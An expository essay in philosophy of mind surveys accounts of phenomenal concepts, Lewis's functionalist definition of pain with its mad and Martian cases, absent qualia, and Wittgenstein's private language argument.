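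In *What Is a Phenomenal Concept?* (2007), Janet Levin says that a phenomenal concept points to a type of experience without presenting it in any particular way. She thinks physicalists shouldn't concede that the quality of the experience must be present to the thinker, because the only support for this comes from intuitions they have already explained away.

Chalmers objects to demonstrative accounts on the ground that Mary already had a bare "this" in her room. Papineau raises another objection, about memory. Suppose you see a bird in your garden and later wonder whether that bird was a migrant. You say "that bird" because you have no name for it. But a demonstrative can refer to something different each time it is used, while your concept keeps referring to the same bird. If it didn't, you couldn't use it to store what you learn. Papineau thinks phenomenal concepts store information about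 experiences in the same way.

Papineau had held a different view in a 2002 book, where he proposed that phenomenal concepts have the form "the experience: ___", with an actual or imagined experience filling the blank. The experience is then part of the concept that refers to it, much as a quoted word is part of the expression that refers to it.

Papineau came to doubt that the model could explain where the general concept of experience comes from. If people derive it from concepts of particular kinds of experience, the explanation is circular, because those were the concepts he wanted to explain. They might instead take it from everyday psychology, which treats experiences as inner causes of behaviour. But then it would be analytic that any experience a person picks out in this way affects behaviour. Papineau thinks this is wrong, because the idea of an experience with no effects is not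 contradictory, even if no such experience exists. An analytic functionalist would disagree, so the argument is mainly useful to other physicalists in deciding how little causal content to put into a phenomenal concept.

### Stored templates

Papineau's later account begins with sensory templates, which are patterns that perception stores and that a later encounter or imagination can reactivate. A thinker can use the same template to think about different things, depending on what information they carry from one encounter to the next. If you see a bird with a missing claw and expect the claw to be missing next time, you are thinking of that individual bird. If you see it eating seeds and expect similar birds to eat seeds, you are thinking of the species. If you expect what you are encountering to stop when you close your eyes and go fuzzy when you are tired, you are thinking of the visual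 experience.

The template normally refers to whatever thing of the relevant kind first produced it. A person can therefore think about something even if they are bad at recognising it, which avoids the difficulty with recognitional accounts. Papineau develops the account for perception and suggests that either it or a closely parallel account also covers pains and emotions.

When people use a phenomenal concept, they have or imagine the experience they are thinking about. But on this account, the experience does not settle what the concept refers to. Papineau accepts that a mental word with no feeling attached would refer to the same experience if it had the same function. His view therefore differs greatly from Russell's. A causal role helps determine what a phenomenal concept refers to, even though the concept includes nothing about causes or effects.

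The account also covers lasting concepts more fully than Chalmers's does. Mary can later truly think "I am not now having or imagining that experience". If every use of the concept required the experience or an image of it, her thought would always be false. Papineau suggests that people can copy the information attached to a template into a non-sensory mental "file", which continues to refer to the same experience. This is much closer to what a patient needs to say that a pain has gone.

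### Why pain and brain activity seem distinct

Papineau replies to Kripke, who thought that identity theorists could not explain why pain and brain activity seem only contingently connected. Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two different men thinks "Cicero is Tully" could be false because they think it is false. We need not suppose that they are really imagining some other man called Cicero. Papineau thinks that zombies likewise seem possible because pain already seems to people to be different from brain activity.

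He traces this impression to a mistake he calls the antipathetic fallacy. Thinking about pain with a phenomenal concept involves a pain or a faint version of one, but thinking about neurons does not. So the neural description seems to leave out the feeling. It does leave it out in the sense that it doesn't produce the feeling, but people conclude from this that it doesn't refer to the feeling either. A thought can refer to something without producing it, as when someone thinks about measles without catching it.

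The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whom the pain task force consulted, has challenged explanations of this kind. They assume that using a phenomenal concept feels different from using a physical or functional one, and Shea argues that existing psychological data undermine this assumption. He suggests that the identities still seem contingent because people typically have only limited means of applying their phenomenal concepts. If he is right, Papineau needs a new explanation of why pain and brain activity seem distinct, but his theory of what phenomenal concepts refer to could still be correct.

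### An experience inside the thought

Balog keeps the comparison with quotation. Like Chalmers, she holds that an experience can be part of a thought about it, but she leaves open whether the experience is physical. If a pain is a brain state, the thought "I have this" contains that brain state.

A concept does not usually refer to a thing just because it contains that thing. The concept of a dog contains no dogs, and although the concept of an atom is presumably made of atoms, that has nothing to do with why it refers to them. Balog therefore has to explain why containment matters for concepts of experience, and she again draws on quotation. People who understand quotation marks accept, without checking anything, that "dog" in quotation marks refers to the word inside them. Balog proposes that a thinker who has a phenomenal concept and the concept of reference is similarly disposed to accept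 that the phenomenal concept refers to the quality present in it.

The same experience could be part of a concept of red experiences in general or of a concept of dark red ones. Balog says that which concept it is depends on which other experiences the person would judge to be of the same kind. This seems open to Papineau's complaint about recognition, because it is hard to see how someone could be consistently wrong about a kind that their own judgments define.

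Balog calls her proposal speculative and leaves open what mental operation does the "quoting", beyond some sort of attention. The proposal covers only direct phenomenal concepts. Someone uses an indirect concept when they tell the dentist "I am not in pain", or when they see another person stub a toe and think that it must hurt. Indirect concepts get their content partly from their links with direct ones.

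The direct concepts seem distinct from physical concepts for two reasons. They come with no description that would let a person work out how they relate to the brain. Also, thinking about an experience with these concepts shares the feel of the experience, which gives the thinker a sense of direct insight into it. Balog concludes that people would find an explanatory gap even if experiences were entirely physical, so dualism adds nothing to the explanation of this gap.

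### Max Black's objection

In 1959, J. J. C. Smart, an early identity theorist, discussed an objection that he thought he had first heard from the philosopher Max Black. Suppose that a pain is a certain brain state. Someone who already knows about the pain would learn something new from this, so they must have been thinking of the pain in some way other than as a brain state. The natural explanation is that they thought of it through another of its properties, such as its feel. But if that property is not physical, the identity theorist has eliminated nonphysical states and is still left with nonphysical properties. Block considers this one of the major arguments for dualism, and wrote *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection* because he thought nobody had adequately refuted it.

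Block replies, in a passage quoted in Balog's survey, that one feeling can do "double duty", as an aspect of both the pain and how the person thinks of the pain. If the feeling is a physical property, it remains physical when it is also part of how the person thinks of the pain. So a physicalist can give the concept a mode of presentation, or way of presenting its referent, without adding a nonphysical property. But the reply assumes that the feeling could be physical, so it blocks the argument for dualism without giving a reason to believe physicalism.

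Zhong (2024), in *Phenomenal Concepts, Direct Reference, and the Problem of Double Aspect*, argues that no view on which phenomenal concepts refer directly can escape the problem. If phenomenal concepts are pure demonstratives, they present experiences in no particular way. But Zhong thinks that cases such as visual agnosia, in which people see things but cannot recognise them, show that a phenomenal mode of presentation is essential. If the experience is itself the mode of presentation and is also a physical property, the phenomenal and physical concepts share a mode of presentation, and it is unclear why they are two concepts.

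Levin would answer the charge against demonstratives by saying that physicalists should deny that an experience needs to be present to the thinker. Balog can answer the other charge by saying that a pain is present in one thought and only described in the other. Thoughts that involve the same property in such different ways could easily have different roles in reasoning, which is how Loar distinguished the concepts. Balog's reply works only if a difference in role can make an identity informative even when people think through the same properties. Zhong's dilemma challenges this assumption but doesn't clearly refute it.

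Physicalists could also give up the claim that phenomenal concepts refer directly. *A descriptivist theory of phenomenal concepts* defends the minority view that people think of experiences through descriptions containing demonstratives for perceived things. Identities between experiences and physical states could then be informative in the ordinary way, but phenomenal concepts would no longer get their content only from attention to an experience.

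### Whether attention reveals what pain is

Attending to a pain seems to show a person what pain is, and some philosophers hold that it does reveal the essence of the experience. This thesis, known as revelation, threatens physicalism because people don't learn that pain involves neurons by attending to it.

Philip Goff develops the threat by distinguishing transparent concepts, which reveal what it is for something to have a property, from opaque concepts, which do not. The type-B materialist seems to need phenomenal concepts to be opaque, since they don't reveal the physical nature of what they refer to. Goff finds it implausible that they are opaque, because a person who feels pain seems to know a good deal about what it is to be in pain.

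Balog accepts that people have direct and substantial insight into their experiences, but denies that this insight concerns the experiences' metaphysical nature. A scientist who understands a brain state analyses it into components, while someone who feels a pain simply has the state and thinks with it. Balog thinks dualists are wrong to expect that reasoning alone can lead from one kind of insight to the other. According to Papineau, a concept of pain, unlike the concept of water, seems bound to refer to the same thing whatever people discover, because the pain seems to be built into the concept. A concept can be stable in this way even if the thinker has no idea what pain is made of.

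These replies weaken the inference from "I know what this feels like" to "I know its whole nature". They are less informative about what a person does learn by feeling pain. According to Balog's survey, Joseph Levine objects that a feeling's physical presence in a thought cannot explain how it comes to be present to the mind. Many things, such as atoms, are physically present in a thought without the thinker knowing anything about them. Balog answers that in this case the thing present is a feeling, but she doesn't claim to explain in physical terms why any brain state is a feeling.

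### Zombies with phenomenal concepts

Chalmers argues against every version of this strategy. For any feature of phenomenal concepts that a physicalist uses to explain the gap, he asks whether we can conceive of a world physically just like ours in which nobody's concepts have that feature. If we can, the physical facts do not explain the feature, and the physicalist faces a second explanatory gap. If we cannot, zombies have concepts with the feature too. But zombies are not in our position with regard to consciousness, since a zombie who says "I am conscious" seems to be wrong, and Zombie Mary seems to learn less than Mary. Chalmers concludes that in this case the feature is too weak to explain what we know about consciousness.

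Carruthers and Veillet answer by accepting that zombies have phenomenal concepts, provided that these are described from the outside, as concepts that people apply to their own perceptual states and that have no links with physical or functional concepts. They compare a zombie with Oscar's twin on Twin Earth, who is right when he says that water is refreshing, although he is talking about XYZ. Similarly, a zombie's word "conscious" refers to the functional state that the zombie has, so "I am conscious" is true when the zombie says it, and zombie Mary learns as much as Mary does, although she learns about something different.

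Carruthers and Veillet then ask what a zombie would think about zombies. Zombie Chalmers would find it conceivable that a physical duplicate of himself lacked "this", and would insist that no physical theory explained "this". He would think these things because his concepts are isolated, not because of his experiences, since he has none. Carruthers and Veillet infer that we think them for the same reason.

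A dualist may object that Chalmers bases his judgment that he is conscious on his awareness of his experiences, while a zombie's judgment has no such basis. Carruthers and Veillet reply that the strategy was meant to explain only why zombies are conceivable and why there seems to be a gap, not consciousness itself. They accept that the strategy is defensive and doesn't show that physicalism is true.

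Papineau is willing to accept either side of Chalmers's dilemma. If the physical facts seem not to explain phenomenal concepts, he says, that is because people can also think about those concepts phenomenally, which leads to the same fallacy again. He is not worried if zombies have the concepts, because he thinks zombies are impossible. He finds a harder case in silicon beings that work exactly as we do but may lack consciousness. He says these beings' concepts would refer to their own states, and would relate the beings to those states just as our concepts relate us to our experiences.

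Many people will find it hard to believe that feeling a pain puts them in no better position than such a being. Carruthers and Veillet's argument explains why people would say they are in a better position whether or not they are, but the feeling plays no part in its explanation of what people think about the feeling. This fits Papineau's templates, where function determines reference, more easily than it fits Balog's idea that a concept refers to a pain because it contains the pain.

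## The case for defining phenomenal terms by causal role

Papineau thinks function determines what a phenomenal concept refers to, but that causes and effects are not part of the concept itself. Analytic functionalists think they are part of it, and that anyone who understands "pain" knows pain's causal role, at least tacitly. Their view grew out of attempts in the 1950s to explain how people could be talking about brain processes without knowing anything about brains.

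### "Something is going on"

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the British philosopher U. T. Place proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain, in the way that lightning is a motion of electric charges. He thought a mistake about words made this hard to accept. When someone sees a green after-image, nothing in the room or the brain is green, so it can seem that the person is aware of a green thing in some inner, nonphysical space. Place called this mistake the phenomenological fallacy. He argued that people learn to describe the things around them before they learn to describe how those things look, and then describe an experience by mentioning what normally produces it. Someone who reports a green after-image means that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light.

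In *Sensations and brain processes*, Smart (1959) turned this observation into an analysis and used it to answer Max Black's objection about nonphysical properties. On his analysis, a person who reports an orange after-image means roughly "There is something going on which is like what is going on when" they are awake, have their eyes open, and really see an orange in good light. Smart called these words topic-neutral because they leave open whether what is going on is physical. An ancient Greek peasant could therefore report a brain process without knowing about brain processes, just as a person who says "someone is in the room" may be truly reporting the presence of a doctor without ever having heard of doctors.

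Smart's analysis requires people to be able to report that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, and he admitted that he wasn't sure they can. People do often notice a family resemblance that they can't describe. But a defender of inward pointing will say that the respect is obvious when the two things are experiences, because they feel alike. Armstrong and Lewis later improved the analysis by defining an experience by its effects as well as its causes. According to *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007), Smart accepted Lewis's formulation, though Smart (2006) still described an experience as the sort he has when a red tomato is in front of him in bright sunlight.

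In 1956, Wilfrid Sellars told a story about how words for inner states could have entered a language. He imagined ancestors who talked only about public things and behaviour. A genius named Jones then proposed that people who act intelligently in silence are having thoughts, which he modelled on spoken sentences. He also proposed that someone who sees a red triangle, or only seems to see one, has an inner impression, which he modelled on the triangle. At first, people applied Jones's words by observing behaviour. Jones then trained them to say what they themselves were thinking or sensing without checking how they were acting.

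In Sellars's story, words for experiences already have a meaning when people learn to use them in direct reports. So the fact that people usually know they are in pain without working it out from evidence doesn't show that "pain" got its meaning from this direct awareness. Physicists can likewise learn to report a particle as soon as they see a trail in a cloud chamber, although "particle" didn't get its meaning from such trails. But Jones also gave impressions a character of their own, by analogy with the colours and shapes of things, so for Sellars, words for impressions were not merely short for descriptions of causes and effects. Lewis kept the story but relied on causal relations alone.

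### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, calls Sellars's story a myth, but possibly a good one. He hypothesizes that words for mental states mean what they would mean if the story had happened. To explain how a theory can give its own new words a meaning, he describes a detective who tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has used these letters as names before, yet the listeners understand them as names for whoever did these things. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and no other three people, did these things, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

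Lewis treats everyday psychology as a theory of this kind. The whole theory would be enormous, but a version with two mental terms is enough to show the method:

- Injury causes pain.
- Pain causes groaning and the desire for relief.
- The desire for relief causes people to rub the injured place.

The next step is to replace "pain" with x and "the desire for relief" with y, and to join the three sentences into one, T(x, y):

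> Injury causes x, x causes groaning and y, and y causes people to rub the injured place.

This sentence contains no words for mental states. Anyone who asserts the theory implies that some pair of states fits it, or ∃x∃y T(x, y), which philosophers call the theory's Ramsey sentence. Lewis thinks they also imply that only one pair does. This gives the definition:

> ⟨pain, the desire for relief⟩ = the one pair ⟨x, y⟩ such that T(x, y)

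Pain is the first member of a pair of states, and the desire for relief is the second. Each helps to define the other, but the definition is not circular, because neither term appears on its right-hand side.

If the theory is slightly mistaken, its words name the states that come closest to fitting it. If no pair of states came close, "pain" would name nothing, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing. If two pairs fitted equally well, "pain" would be like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. Lewis at first thought that such a phrase also names nothing, but later leaned towards calling it ambiguous.

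To build the full theory, Lewis would collect all the platitudes about how mental states relate to stimuli, behaviour and one another, along with others such as "toothache is a kind of pain". He would include only common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, what everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on, because the meanings of words are common knowledge too. Most of the platitudes, but not necessarily all, must be true for the definition to work.

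Colour experience raises a further worry about circularity. It is natural to define the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to cause, and red things as those that tend to cause this sensation. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis proposes defining the colour and the sensation together, as the pair that plays a certain joint role.

Lewis then argues that mental states are brain states:

1. Mental state M is the state that occupies causal role R (by the definition of M).
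2. Neural state N is the state that occupies causal role R (by physiology).
3. Therefore, M is N.

Smart had recommended the identity theory because it made for a simpler picture of the world. If Lewis is right, the argument doesn't need simplicity, because the identity follows once physiologists find out which state occupies the role, as it did for the detective's listeners. Lewis says the definition allows the occupant to be neural activity, a pattern of charges on a silicon chip, the jangling of a huge number of beer cans or something nonphysical.

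The first premise is the claim about meaning. Lewis called it a working hypothesis that he had not tested, and offered one piece of evidence, the "strong odor of analyticity" about the platitudes. Many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible, the view that talk about mental states is talk about dispositions to behave. If Lewis's hypothesis is true, they had noticed a real connection in meaning between mental terms and behaviour, but overstated it. This explanation is reasonable, but the opinions of mid-century philosophers are weak evidence about what "pain" means to everyone else.

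Unlike behaviourists, functionalists treat pain as a real cause of groaning and define it partly by its relations to other mental states. Block describes Hilary Putnam's counterexample to behaviourism, a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have all the behavioural dispositions of people who don't. Lewis can allow for a resolute deceiver who hides pain, because a state that typically causes groaning need not do so every time.

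Lewis's method also leaves room for the idea that people cannot be wrong about being in pain. Suppose one of the platitudes is that people believe they are in pain only when they are, and that no states deserve the names "pain" and "the belief that one is in pain" unless they fit it. Then the belief could never occur without the pain, because a state that did so would not count as that belief. Lewis neither accepted nor rejected these suppositions. If they hold, the certainty comes from a definition, though others explain it by acquaintance with experience.

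### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis's 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" describes two characters who pose problems for simpler theories of pain. The madman's pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no desire to get rid of it. The Martian reacts to injury as we do but has no neurons. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet inflate. The Martian is never in pain if pain is C-fibre stimulation, and the madman is never in pain if pain is whatever plays the pain role in the individual.

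Lewis thought that the madman and the Martian could both be in pain, so he made the role relative to a population. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain in members of that population. An individual is in pain if they are in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays this role in other people, and the Martian is in pain because he has the inflated cavities that play it in other Martians. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) draws the same lesson for beliefs and desires, and criticises his earlier attempt to work them out from facts about one individual.

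Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, quotes four criteria that Lewis gives for the appropriate population. It should be the human population, it should include the individual, the individual should be unexceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Alward objects that these criteria don't settle the case of a Martian who is also mad, because three populations each meet two of them. The human population is human and a natural kind. The Martian population includes the individual and is a natural kind. The population of mad Martians includes the individual, who is unexceptional in it.

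Lewis wanted the Martians to be the relevant population, and he could get this result by giving more weight to belonging and to natural kinds. Alward argues that the other two criteria would still conflict. The madman might be unexceptional in some wider biological group, so to group him with humans, being human has to count for more than being unexceptional. But an intelligent robot should be grouped with similar robots, which are not a natural kind, and this requires being unexceptional to count for more than being human.

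*Of Mice and Madmen* objects that Lewis's recipe leaves mental states almost completely indeterminate, so that any given person is in pain on one perfectly fitting interpretation and in pleasure on another. Lewis might reply that interpretations must sort physical states into natural groups, since he held that most ways of grouping things are unnatural.

A stranger consequence is called "anesthesia by genocide". Suppose a state plays the pain role in most people but the hunger role in a few, including one man. On Lewis's theory, this man is in pain whenever he is in that state. If he killed everyone in whom the state plays the pain role, the state would play the hunger role in everyone left, so his pain would turn into hunger although nothing inside him had changed.

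A defender of Lewis can count the dead as members of the population. But then events in the distant past could determine whether someone is in pain or hungry, even if those events left no trace in that person's nervous system. People accept something like this for species, since a bear born to grizzlies is not a polar bear, however closely it resembles one. It is much harder to accept for pain, because how someone feels seems to depend on what is happening inside them.

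Michael Raven defends Lewis's theory in *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012), while acknowledging that it is widely derided. He develops a new version that he considers immune to the most prominent objections, and argues that only a mixed theory can explain certain cases in which it is plausibly indeterminate whether something is in pain. If some cases are indeterminate, a tie between populations, such as Alward's, might not count against the theory. But the genocide case doesn't seem indeterminate, because it seems clear that killing other people would not stop the man's pain.

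### How pain feels

At the end of the 1980 paper, Lewis answered the objection that his account describes what pain does but leaves out how it feels. He argued that pain is a feeling and that having it is the same as feeling it, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how that state feels. He compared ignoring the feeling to considering whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors.

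Lewis and Kripke agree that whatever feels like pain is pain. But for Lewis, causal role determines which states are pain, and so also which states feel like pain. This answers the charge that he changed the subject, but it doesn't show that his theory of the feeling is correct.

Mary presents a harder problem, because she knows all about the causal role of seeing red and still seems to learn something when she sees it. Lewis's *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. No lesson can teach people what it is like to taste Vegemite. Lewis conceded that if tasting it gave them a kind of information that materialists and functionalists had overlooked, both views would be defeated.

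Lewis therefore denied that they gain any information. He said they instead gain abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict by imagining it whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He credited this reply to the philosopher Laurence Nemirow.

Lewis illustrated this with an imaginary device that stores and reasons with whatever people tell it. When someone shows it a pattern, the device also makes a template that it can use to recognise the pattern later. It might have a full description of a pattern but be unable to make the template until someone showed it the pattern. It would then gain an ability but no information, and Lewis suggests that we might be rather like that.

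In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis allows that Mary may also gain a new relation of acquaintance or a new way of representing experiences, but he denies that she rules out any possibility her physical knowledge had left open. This brings him close to the physicalists who say that she gains a phenomenal concept, although they would usually add that she comes to know a fact in a new form.

The ability reply has trouble with very specific experiences. A minute after looking at one exact shade of red, a person may be unable to imagine it or distinguish it from similar shades. Yet while they are looking at it, they seem to know what it is like to see it. Lewis would have to find a suitable ability that they have at that moment, or deny that they know what it is like.

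### Whether "pain" is rigid

On Lewis's definition, "pain" is not rigid. A different state might have occupied the pain role, just as, in Block's comparison, a different number might have been "the winning number". So "pain is C-fibre stimulation" could be true without being necessary, and Kripke's argument against the identity theory, which assumes that both terms are rigid, would fail.

Kripke thought it absurd that the very pain someone now has could have existed without being a mental state. Lewis accepts that the neural state that is in fact pain might have lacked pain's causal role, and says that it would then not have deserved the name. He doesn't share Kripke's intuition about rigidity, and he argues against it. He asks the reader to remember being in severe pain and imagine that some other state had occupied the pain role, with everything else as similar as possible. Lewis thinks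 you could not have told the difference without laborious investigation. But if "pain" rigidly names the actual state, you would not have been in pain in the imagined situation, and you could hardly have failed to notice.

Kripke can reply that the argument assumes that a different state in the same role would feel the same. If it felt different, you could have told the two situations apart. If it felt the same, he would say that it was pain too. In *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, Pelman considers the intuition that "pain" should apply, in every possible situation, to all and only the states that feel like pain. Both views fit this intuition, because Kripke takes the feel to be essential to pain and sufficient for it, while Lewis takes feeling like pain to be the same thing as occupying the pain role. Pelman concludes that the intuition cannot show whether "pain" is rigid. It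 also cannot show that inward pointing fixes the meaning of "pain", unless there is an independent reason to separate the feel from the role.

Many functionalists use "pain" for the property of being in some state that plays the pain role. Lewis agrees that this property exists and that "being in pain" can rigidly name it, but he won't call it pain because it lumps together very different physical states in different creatures. Pain obviously has effects, and he thinks such a miscellany cannot cause anything. A blog post, *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities*, identifies a tension in his view. If "pain" applies to one state in humans and another in Martians, it seems to name the kind of miscellany Lewis wanted to avoid. But Lewis's dispute with other functionalists makes little difference to whether "pain" has a functional definition, since both sides make the pain role part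 of the word's meaning.

### Absent qualia and zombies

A definition as simple as the two-term one also fits things that seem to feel nothing. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, notes that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states with the right causal relations. A fuller theory would exclude this machine, so Block describes a more elaborate system, a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights show what the sense organs are receiving, buttons control the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the system's current state. Each man has one simple task, such as pressing a certain button and changing the card if a certain light comes on while the card reads "G". Together they simulate a particular human being. In another version, the population of China does the same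 work by radio.

It seems doubtful that Block's system of little men feels anything. Philosophers call such cases absent qualia, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. Zombies are a more extreme case, since they match human beings physically as well as functionally. An identity theorist can agree that Block's system is not in pain, since it has no C-fibres, but must deny that zombies are possible. A functionalist must deny that either case is possible.

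This is a greater difficulty for analytic functionalists than for empirical ones. If "pain" means the state with the pain role, then describing a state as having that role but not being pain should be contradictory, like describing a bachelor as married. Yet many competent speakers find it easy to conceive of such a state. An empirical functionalist can say that it is conceivable but impossible, like water that is not H2O. Making the role relative to a population doesn't help Lewis, because there could be a whole species of systems like Block's.

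Analytic functionalists can reply that contradictions are sometimes hard to see, as in a long calculation. They can also say that Block's robot example misleads by drawing attention to the little men inside. Neurons examined one at a time don't look capable of feeling anything either. The second reply gives some reason to distrust the intuition about the robot, but it does less to explain why zombies seem conceivable, since nobody has to picture anything unusual inside a zombie's head.

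The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that absent qualia are impossible. Part of the role of pain is to make people believe they are in pain, so a state with the same role but no feel would produce the same belief. Shoemaker reasoned that if such a state were possible, the feel of a real pain would make no difference to what people believe about it, and they could not know by introspection that their states feel like anything. Since they do know this, he concluded that such a state is impossible.

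This argument is effective against defenders of inward pointing because it starts from something they insist on, that people know how their experiences feel. But even if something else could have had the same effects as the feel, it doesn't follow that the feel has none. Some clocks run on batteries, but the spring in a spring-driven clock still moves its hands. Shoemaker could answer that a belief is not knowledge if the person would have held it without the feel. That standard is very demanding, since it would also imply that people don't know they are awake if they could dream that they were. Chalmers would reject the argument earlier, because he thinks an experience can be part of a belief about it, in which case a person with the feel and a person without it would not have the same belief.

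### Whether the platitudes are part of the meaning

Even people who reject absent qualia may doubt that everyday beliefs about pain are part of the word's meaning. Someone could learn that a familiar belief about pain was false and go on using "pain" as before. Lewis's definition allows for this, because it requires only that most of these platitudes be true. On his view, it is analytic that either pain does not exist or most of our platitudes about it are true.

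In a note to *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says, contrary to his 1972 paper, that finding the principles of everyday psychology takes more than gathering platitudes. He compares these principles to grammar because people can tell whether a particular explanation of someone's behaviour conforms to them, but cannot state them systematically. This makes it less surprising that speakers do not recognise the definition of "pain" when they hear it. But it also weakens his original evidence, since the platitudes that sounded analytic may not be the principles that define the word.

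Functionalists can also deal with this doubt by giving up the claim about meaning and keeping the claim about the nature of pain. Block uses "Psychofunctionalism" for a version of empirical functionalism that takes the causal role of pain from scientific psychology. Its defenders replace mental terms with variables, as Lewis does, but start from this science instead of common sense. They can therefore include inputs and outputs such as signals in particular neurons, while analytic functionalists can mention only those that common sense recognises, such as nearby objects and movements of the body. Psychofunctionalists don't claim that the causal role is part of the meaning of "pain", so they can accept that inward pointing ties the word to the state.

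Block argues that neither version gives the right results. Analytic functionalism is too liberal, because it implies that things like his robot feel pain. Psychofunctionalists can exclude the robot by adding detail to the role, but their theory then becomes chauvinist, meaning it implies that some creatures that feel pain do not. For example, it might imply that a Martian who recoils and weeps is not in pain, because Martian minds process information differently from ours. Functionalists had made the same complaint about the identity theory. Block's dilemma depends on people's judgments about which strange creatures feel pain, and there is no agreed way to check those judgments.

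### Returning to functional analysis

Tartaglia (2013), in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, argues that physicalists abandoned functional analyses too early. Place and Smart believed in sensations but not in phenomenal properties, whereas physicalists who followed Loar accepted phenomenal properties and tried to fit them into the physical world. Tartaglia thinks this cannot succeed. If pain is essentially the way it appears to the person, and pain is C-fibre stimulation, then a complete scientific description of C-fibre stimulation would have to mention how pain appears, but such a description does not mention this.

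Tartaglia concludes that phenomenal concepts misrepresent the states they refer to. A child may think of whales as big fish, and later drop the idea of a fish while keeping the concept of a whale. Tartaglia thinks people could likewise drop the phenomenal part of their concept of pain and keep the functional part, which he says secures its reference. He lists three advantages of functional analyses. They are compatible with physicalism, they explain how the concept of an experience differs from a neuroscientist's concept of the same state, and they let us combine reasoning about experiences with the rest of our reasoning.

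Tartaglia revives Place's idea of the phenomenological fallacy to explain why people believe in phenomenal properties. Someone who closes their eyes and seems to see a red patch takes the redness to be a property of their experience. Tartaglia says they are only in the type of state they are usually in when they see something red. This explanation works better for colours than for pains. People ordinarily attribute redness to the things they see, so it is easy to understand how they could wrongly attribute it to an experience as well. It is much less clear what external thing they could have taken the painfulness of a headache from.

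Tartaglia also blames nearly four centuries of dualist philosophy for making phenomenal concepts seem natural. If that is the main cause, people never influenced by dualism should tend not to think of pain in terms of how it feels. He cites a doubt about whether even the ancient Greeks had phenomenal concepts, but this is weak support for a claim about how people would think without dualism.

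## The case for public criteria and against private naming

Inward pointing and functional definition both assume that "pain" is a word for a state inside a person, but they disagree about how the word came to stand for that state. Ludwig Wittgenstein questions this assumption in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He treats the question of how words refer to sensations as the same question as how people learn what those words mean.

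Wittgenstein suggests an answer in §244. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use instead. An imagined opponent asks whether "pain" then really means crying. Wittgenstein answers that the words replace crying and do not describe it. A child who says "it hurts" is doing something more like crying than reporting what he has found inside himself.

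Other people rely on public criteria to say that the child is in pain, such as his injury, his cries and the circumstances, and they may be wrong if he is pretending. The child doesn't apply these criteria to himself. On this view, "pain" has its meaning because people share a practice of expressing pain, noticing it in others, comforting them and sometimes doubting them.

Wittgenstein's view differs from Sellars's story about Jones, in which words for inner states begin as part of a theory. It also isn't behaviourism, since he says no difference could be greater than that between pain behaviour with pain and pain behaviour without it. He denies only that "pain" has to work as a label for an object, as "chair" does.

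Wittgenstein would have objected to functional definitions too. In §308 he says that philosophers go wrong when they talk of mental states and processes but leave their nature undecided, expecting to find out more later. He compares this to the decisive move in a conjuring trick, which looks innocent to the audience. Smart and Lewis later did this when they left it to physiologists to find out what a sensation is. A functionalist can reply that people once talked about heat without knowing what it was, and did find out.

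The suggestion about crying is plausible for a child's first uses of "hurts" but fits other uses less well. Someone who says "if I'm still in pain tomorrow, I'll see a dentist" is not expressing pain, and neither is someone who says "I'm not in pain". Wittgenstein says that the expression is only the beginning of what people do with the word, but he gives little detail about how the later uses develop from it. He also needs a reason to connect learning with reference so closely, since people can learn "gold" in many ways without changing what it refers to. His main reason is an argument that a speaker who tried to do without the shared practice would fail to name anything.

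### The diary

The argument concerns a language that only its speaker could understand, because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker could know about. A secret code is not private in this sense. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives the example of Samuel Pepys, who wrote parts of his diary in a code that other people eventually read.

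Ordinary English words for sensations are connected with wincing, crying and injury, so they can't be used in a private language. Wittgenstein therefore supposes that someone has sensations but no natural way of expressing them. In §258 this person keeps a diary of a certain sensation, writing "S" on each day it occurs. They can't define "S" in words, because other people could then understand it. Instead they point to the sensation inwardly, by concentrating on it as they write the sign.

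Wittgenstein asks what this ceremony achieves, since a definition has to give the sign a meaning that it keeps afterwards. The diarist replies that concentrating on the sensation impresses its connection with "S" on their mind. Wittgenstein objects that this can only mean they will remember the connection correctly in future, and they have no criterion of correctness. He adds that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that we can't talk about "right" here.

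Suppose the diarist first writes "S" on Monday and then again on Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* considers two things "S" could mean on Thursday.

If "S" in Thursday's entry means the kind of sensation the diarist is having that day, the entry cannot be false, because the sensation that is supposed to make it true also gives "S" its meaning. Similarly, if you point at an unfamiliar object and say "this is S", meaning by "S" whatever the object is, you have at best defined a word and haven't said anything about the object. A diary of such entries would not record whether Thursday's sensation was like Monday's.

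Chalmers calls Mary's belief "E = R" incorrigible, but it is open to the same suspicion. He defends it by saying that Mary can also apply R to other experiences. But she can do this only if R keeps its meaning from one experience to the next, and the diarist needs the same of "S".

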